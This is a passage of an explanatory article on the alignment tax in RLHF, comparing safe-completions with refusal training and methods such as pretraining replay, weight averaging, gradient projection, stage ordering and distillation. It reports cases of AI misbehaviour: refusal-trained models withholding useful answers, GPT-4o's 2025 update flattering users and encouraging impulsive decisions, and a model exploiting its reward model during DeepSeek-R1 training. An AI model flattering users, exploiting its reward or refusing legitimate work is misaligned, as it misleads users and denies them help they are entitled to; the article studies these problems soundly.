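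Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with safe-completions and one with refusal training. A reasoning model graded their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses, its helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 was slightly but significantly higher for benign and dual-use requests, and more than a point higher for malicious ones.

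The large gain on malicious requests may come from more constructive refusals rather than from the model using more of its skills. A bare refusal scored 1, a response that added safety education scored 2, and one that offered concrete alternatives could score 3. The benign requests are a better measure of the alignment tax, and the gain on those was small. The averages also cover only each model's safe responses, so the two models' scores can come from somewhat different sets of prompts.

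Human reviewers also preferred the new method. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%; the rest were ties.

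GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, beat o3 on both measures by similar or larger margins. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit topics to allow general information that it used to prohibit.

Safe-completions can also make a model withhold more. GPT-5 declined to do the pyrotechnics calculation that o3 had completed, and instead offered a checklist of specifications to request from the manufacturer and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed fireworks technician would have found o3's answer more useful, though OpenAI may well be right to accept being less useful to legitimate users. Yuan and colleagues tested only safety-related prompts, so their results can't show whether the method preserves reading comprehension or translation.

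### Pleasing people without helping them

Raters can only reward what seems helpful to them, which may not be what helps the user. In a test example that Anthropic's researchers wrote, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it confidently explains the Electoral College but gets the number of electors wrong. The researchers considered the first response better because it was honest, but their reward models scored the second much higher. Putting helpfulness first could make this problem worse, because the honest response gives the user almost no information.

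The example may be unusually hard for the reward models, since people wrote both responses and the training data contained only text from models. But Anthropic found a similar weakness in its raters. It told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have caught with a single click.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

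OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and the main reward signal favours a frank response over a flattering one by 1 point. If each of three changes moves the score 0.4 points towards flattery, any one of them alone leaves the frank response ahead by 0.6. Together they put the flattering response ahead by 0.2, and RL then trains the model to flatter.

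OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations, which include maths, coding and chat, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A model can flatter users, for example by praising a bad business plan, and still solve maths problems correctly. The problem here was flattery, not refusal or, as far as OpenAI's tests could show, a loss of skill.

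The episode is only indirect evidence about raters who put helpfulness first. ChatGPT's users gave quick reactions to their own conversations, while InstructGPT's raters followed detailed written instructions, which for the final evaluation included marking down rambling answers and preferring responses that corrected a false premise. In an early explanation, OpenAI also attributed the episode to several changes made together, including changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so the thumbs-up data may not have been the main cause. However, The Decoder reports that the company admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

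Clearer instructions might help raters distinguish being useful from being agreeable, but they may not be enough. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawal, OpenAI promised changes to training and to the instructions the model itself receives. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix and considered flattery an industry-wide problem.

### Disagreement about what is harmful

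An order of priorities helps only if raters can tell when two values conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't express a stable opinion, especially on questions of value. People may make up a preference on the spot or interpret the same question differently. In an analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who used those verdicts to decide when safety should override helpfulness would decide some cases differently depending on whose ratings were kept.

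Raters' working conditions may matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a rater's psychological state could consistently influence their choices, though the size of any effect is unknown. Harmlessness data might be especially vulnerable to any such effect, because collecting it can expose people to upsetting material. Anthropic warned its crowdworkers about this and let them switch to the helpfulness task. Using a language model as the rater might not solve the problem, since it could pass on biases learned from earlier human ratings.

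The right balance also depends on the situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that people may want a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting but dislike the same caution in casual conversation. It recommends labels for individual rules and guidelines tied to specific policies. For the question about cleaning products, such a guideline could tell raters to mark down a refusal and reward a clear list of combinations to avoid, without asking them to put helpfulness first on every other question.

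## How do these measures compare with replaying pretraining data, averaging weights and reordering training?

InstructGPT lost benchmark performance during RL, and OpenAI recovered most of it by mixing pretraining text back into the training, a method called replay. Replay can protect skills that the RL prompts leave out, because a change that damages the model's French, for example, will raise its loss on any French text in the mix. Other developers average the weights from before and after RLHF, alter the updates, or reorder the stages of training.

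### Replaying pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues called their version PPO-ptx. It adds one term to the usual objective:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ × E[ log π(z) ].

The new average is over random passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(z) is the log probability the policy assigns to z. The coefficient γ sets how much the objective rewards better prediction of ordinary text. InstructGPT used γ = 27.8 with its usual β of 0.02. Setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO.

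Training used eight pretraining passages for each RL episode, or about two million in all. For each minibatch, the code computed the RL gradient, then the pretraining gradient, and added them. With four passages per episode, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Thirty-two gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but made training take several times as long. OpenAI chose eight as a compromise, which doubled the training time.

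OpenAI tested values of γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, by training 1.3B policies and scoring them on DROP and SQuADv2. Values of 20 or more reversed the drop in scores, which a hundredfold increase in the KL coefficient β did not. A larger γ also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but its exact value made little difference to human ratings.

The table below gives the results for InstructGPT. The PPO and PPO-ptx policies both started from SFT models trained with some pretraining text, so comparing the last two columns nearly isolates the effect of replaying pretraining data during RL.

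| Test | Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 175B | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 175B | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot | 175B | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 175B | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 175B | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 175B | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 175B | 25.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
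| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 1.3B | 19.3% | 52.4% | 28.5% |

Replaying pretraining data recovered all of the lost performance on few-shot SQuADv2, about three-quarters on few-shot DROP and 69% on zero-shot translation. It recovered only 15% on zero-shot DROP, where SFT seems to have caused most of the loss.

Replay lowered the scores in the TruthfulQA rows. PPO had raised the 175B model's score by 50 points, and replay removed about an eighth of that gain. For the 1.3B model, it removed nearly three-quarters. A plausible reason is that internet text repeats the misconceptions TruthfulQA asks about, so a model that trains on it again relearns them. The drop was also larger with some prompts. When the prompt told the 175B model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 94.4% of the PPO model's answers were true, compared with 61.0% of the PPO-ptx model's.

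Raters liked models trained with replay (PPO-ptx) and without it about equally, but they rated the larger PPO-ptx models slightly lower on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Replay also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every 1.3B and 6B run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

The main practical obstacle to replaying pretraining data is access to it. OpenAI had GPT-3's pretraining text, but someone who fine-tunes another company's open model usually has only the weights.

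### Averaging weights

If the weights from both before and after RLHF are available, a developer can average them. With θ₀ for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the new model has the weights

(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ,

where α is between 0 and 1. If RLHF moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.60, then α = 0.4 sets it to 0.54. This needs no further training, so trying another α costs only the time to run the benchmarks.

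Averaging weights resembles decoding-time realignment, which mixes the outputs of the same two models. Averaging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original, but its result is harder to predict from theory. A network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so weights halfway between two models needn't produce behaviour halfway between them.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with other ways of limiting forgetting, mostly on their OpenLLaMA-3B model trained by rejection sampling. They varied the strength of each method and plotted the reward against benchmark scores, to see which kept the most skill at a given reward. They tried:

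- stopping after two, four, six or eight of the ten rounds of training
- penalising the distance between the new weights and the old ones
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that add to them
- distillation, which penalises differences between the outputs of the new model and the old one
- a moving average of the weights during training.

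All of these reduced the alignment tax, and all of them lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative.

The comparison with replay was closer. OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public, so Lin and colleagues could mix in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on translation and common-sense questions. They suggest that the sample was too small to cover every skill. Four times 400 million tokens is 1.6 billion, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the full dataset. (The paper gives 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another, which both seem too low.)

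This was probably a weaker form of replay than OpenAI's. Lin and colleagues controlled its strength only through the amount of text, while OpenAI used eight passages per episode and also multiplied the gradient from those passages by 27.8. The coefficients aren't directly comparable because the two projects used different RLHF methods, but we still can't conclude from this result that averaging would have beaten PPO-ptx on InstructGPT.

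Lin and colleagues also trained policies with PPO at KL coefficients (β) of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They couldn't usefully test values below 0.05, because the model collapsed before reaching its best reward. The larger penalties prevented some forgetting, but averaging weights kept much more skill for the same reward. The limited benefit of larger penalties agrees with what OpenAI found when it raised β on a different model.

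### A separate ratio for each group of layers

Lin and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why averaging works. In the model, each network relies on n features, any of which can fail. Averaging combines the two networks' features, and different features are less likely to fail together. If the two tasks are similar and the networks share no features, averaging helps as much as doubling n. It doesn't help if the networks use exactly the same features or if the tasks are unrelated.

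In theory, averaging the early layers of a language model should help the most, because they represent things that most tasks need, such as the meanings of words. Lin and colleagues tested this by dividing the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaging one group at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They found the same with models trained by PPO and DPO.

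They then gave each group its own ratio, a method they call heterogeneous model averaging. With an overall α of 0.3, the three groups might have ratios of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. To choose the ratios, the method works as follows:

1. The RLHF model writes responses to the training prompts.
2. The method keeps about 2,000 of the responses with the highest rewards.
3. An optimiser adjusts the three ratios, and nothing else, to make those responses as likely as possible while α stays fixed.

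The optimiser uses only responses that earned a high reward, so only the fixed α protects old skills. Using six or nine groups instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, presumably because the optimiser had more freedom to increase the reward.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. This is surprising, because they define α as the weight on the RLHF model, so 0.2 would keep only a fifth of the change that RLHF made. In some places they may have used α for the weight on the older model instead. Their two formulas for the layer ratios also disagree, since the ratios average to α in one and add up to α in the other. It is therefore safer to test several values than to copy this one.

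The method slightly improved two public models trained with DPO. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| with layer-wise averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| with layer-wise averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

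Every score rose, which is encouraging, but the table has no error bars and some of the gains are tiny. It also leaves out the models' scores before DPO, so it doesn't show what share of the capability loss the method removed. The experiments used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and benchmarks much like those on which InstructGPT got worse. None of the benchmarks tests programming or long chains of reasoning, where a small change to the weights could have different effects.

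### Removing the part of an update that causes harm

Averaging weights shrinks every change RLHF made, whether or not it damaged another skill. Gradient projection tries to remove only the damaging part of each update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to safety training with SFT and DPO in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of the safety loss is g = (1, 2), and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce that loss. The gradient of the loss on a reference task, such as answering factual questions, is u = (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The inner product of g and u is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Because it is negative, a step that lowers the safety loss will raise the reference loss. The method subtracts the part of g that lies along u:

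g − (g · u) u = (1, 2) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.6, 1.2).

The new gradient is at right angles to u, so a small step along it leaves the reference loss almost unchanged. With a step size of 0.01, the original update would lower the safety loss by about 0.05 and raise the reference loss by 0.01. The projected update lowers the safety loss by about 0.04, so protecting the reference task reduces progress on safety by a fifth in this example.

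With several reference tasks, the method removes the part of the gradient that lies along each task's gradient. The reference gradients change as the weights move, so Sun and colleagues recomputed them every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT. They don't dwell on one drawback, which is that when the inner product is positive, the safety update would have improved the reference task, and projection removes that benefit too.

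Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. They computed one reference gradient from helpfulness data and another from truthfulness data. The table shows their SFT results. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, IFEval tests how precisely it follows instructions, and SimpleQA tests it on short factual questions.

| Training | Qwen: StrongReject | Qwen: IFEval | Qwen: SimpleQA | Llama: StrongReject | Llama: IFEval | Llama: SimpleQA |
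|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 97.3 | 57.1 | 0.7 |
| SFT with weight averaging | 66.7 | 61.7 | 2.2 | 77.3 | 64.0 | 1.4 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.5 | 51.4 | 0.7 | 96.6 | 51.2 | 0.4 |
| SFT with general data | 70.4 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 71.4 | 58.6 | 3.5 |
| SFT with projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 3.6 | 94.8 | 60.3 | 2.9 |

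Projection kept more than 90% of the safety gain on StrongReject for both models. It also restored most of what Qwen had lost on IFEval, but only about a third of what Llama had lost. Averaging kept more of Llama's ability to follow instructions than projection did, but lost about half of the safety gain. The table includes only one averaged model per training run, and a different averaging ratio would have given a different balance. The results are therefore consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that averaging has a good trade-off, but they also show that averaging can remove much of the safety gain.

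The "general data" row doesn't test PPO-ptx. It mixes in 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, which contains responses to chat prompts instead of pretraining text.

Sun and colleagues also report an "average gain" across ten benchmarks, which projection raised from 33.98% to 42.74% when they trained Qwen with SFT followed by DPO. This figure is an average of percentage changes from the starting model, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. SimpleQA alone accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. The model answered 3.33% of SimpleQA questions correctly before safety training, 0.53% after training without projection, and 3.03% after training with it. Sun and colleagues warn readers to rely on the individual benchmarks.

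The method protects the skills that its reference data covers. In a DPO experiment, a helpfulness gradient alone left Qwen's SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while a truthfulness gradient alone raised it to 3.17%. A developer who wants to protect translation would presumably need some translation examples. In Sun and colleagues' tests, 100 to 200 examples per reference gradient were enough.

Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and SFT with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. The experiments did not include PPO or any other RL with a learned reward, where gradients are noisier and the model trains on its own changing responses.

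### Changing the order of the training stages

Developers can also choose when in training to use human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained against a reward model for helpfulness learned to exploit the reward, and that its performance on complex reasoning could fall as a result. This gave DeepSeek a reason to postpone human preferences until after reasoning training. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA instead put RLHF before reasoning training.

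| Stage | DeepSeek-R1 | Nemotron-Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT on worked reasoning | SFT |
| 2 | RL on reasoning, with automatic checks | RLHF |
| 3 | SFT on reasoning and general tasks | RL on following instructions |
| 4 | RL on all tasks, with automatic checks and preference rewards | RL on maths |
| 5 | | RL on code |
| 6 | | RL on software engineering |

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) argues that DeepSeek could use preference rewards in the last stage only because earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. The last stage also kept the automatic checks for reasoning problems, so a policy that got worse at maths would have lost reward. According to Lambert, the larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow much the same recipe. Qwen3-32B's slight losses in its last stage suggest that the damage can be small, but no later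 stage repairs it.

NVIDIA started with RLHF because it makes responses less wordy and repetitive. A reasoning model must reach an answer within a limited number of tokens, 64,000 in one example, so wasting fewer of them improves its results. This order also lets later training repair any damage that RLHF does to maths or programming. Translation has no training stage of its own, so it wouldn't get the same protection.

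With NVIDIA's order, later stages could undo what the model learned from human preferences. This is less worrying given the evidence that RL with automatic checks causes little forgetting. But the two projects used different models and data, so we can't tell from their final scores which order preserves more of what a model has learned. A fair test would run the same stages in both orders from the same starting model.

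*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which covers the next version of NVIDIA's model, reports that training in a well-designed order causes much less forgetting than training in an arbitrary one. But scores in different categories still rose and fell as the researchers added more training tasks, and each stage brought its own trade-offs.

### Restoring skills from earlier checkpoints

NVIDIA added a stage of on-policy distillation to rebalance the model's skills. The model in training, called the student, generates a response. A second model, the teacher, assigns a probability to each token of that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

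In a common version, the signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the signal is −2.30, and training makes it less likely. A 500-token response gets 500 signals, whereas a reward model gives it one score. The average of these signals, with the sign reversed, is the KL divergence per token from the teacher, so the method works like a KL penalty with the teacher as the reference model.

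NVIDIA's researchers took their teachers from the same training run, picking the checkpoint with the best score in each category of benchmark. If the model's maths score peaked after the fourth stage and then fell slightly, the checkpoint from that stage became the maths teacher. An ordinary KL penalty holds the policy near one reference model with all its weaknesses, while this method can use the best available model for each kind of prompt. They also found the method more efficient than GRPO.

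Teachers can also come from separate training runs. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a small model for robots and other devices whose developers trained one teacher for each field. They trained a single student on roughly equal amounts of data from each teacher, and added verifiable rewards based on whether the student's complete answers were right. The paper lists averaging weights, training on all the RL tasks together, and training on them in sequence as practical alternatives, so weight averaging was still in use in 2026.

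On-policy distillation doesn't need a reward for each field. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) describes this as a major advantage. It trains small models on maths, science and programming questions together, with larger models from the same family as teachers. On-policy distillation could also be useful for skills like translation, which have no simple automatic check, because an earlier checkpoint that translates well could act as the teacher.

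However, the student learns only from the prompts it trains on. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) warns that a student can match its teachers almost perfectly on familiar kinds of task without gaining all of their ability on unfamiliar ones. If so, good scores in the trained categories could hide a remaining alignment tax elsewhere. Judging by Chen and colleagues' experiments in *Retaining by Doing*, distillation on the student's own responses should at least cause less new forgetting than SFT on a fixed set of answers.

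### Data, compute and timing

The methods differ a lot in what they require. The compute column gives the cost compared with the same training without the measure.

| Measure | Extra data | Extra compute | Works on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse RL prompts | Prompts for each skill, and a reward that can judge the answers | None if the number of episodes stays the same | No |
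| Larger KL coefficient | None | None if training already uses a reference model | Only approximately, by mixing two models' outputs at twice the running cost |
| Better preference data | New or corrected comparisons | Retraining the reward model and the policy | No |
| PPO-ptx | Pretraining text | About twice the training time | No |
| Weight averaging | None, or about 2,000 high-reward responses for layer-wise ratios | Very little | Yes, with the weights from before RLHF |
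| Gradient projection | 100 to 200 examples for each reference gradient | About 60% more time in one SFT run | No |
| Different stage order | None | None if the stages stay the same | No |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts for each skill, and a teacher that is good at it | One more training stage | Yes, as further training |

Averaging weights is the obvious thing to try first on a finished model, because it takes little effort and leaves the original weights unchanged. But it requires the earlier checkpoint, which many companies don't publish.

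The choice of measure during training depends largely on whether the developer knows which skills are at risk. Diverse prompts, projection and distillation all need examples of the skills to protect. Replay doesn't require the developer to identify those skills, because a large sample of pretraining text touches on most of what the model has learned, though rare skills may hardly appear in it. A KL penalty and weight averaging don't require this either, but both limit useful changes along with harmful ones.

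Developers can also combine these methods. InstructGPT, for example, needed a KL penalty as well as replay. Weight averaging can follow any of the other measures, since it needs only two sets of weights.

Researchers have directly compared only some of the measures in the table. Lin and colleagues tested averaging against replay and the KL penalty, and Sun and colleagues tested averaging against projection. Neither group varied the preference data or the range of RL prompts, so their results can't show whether a developer would keep more capability by improving those or by averaging the weights afterwards.
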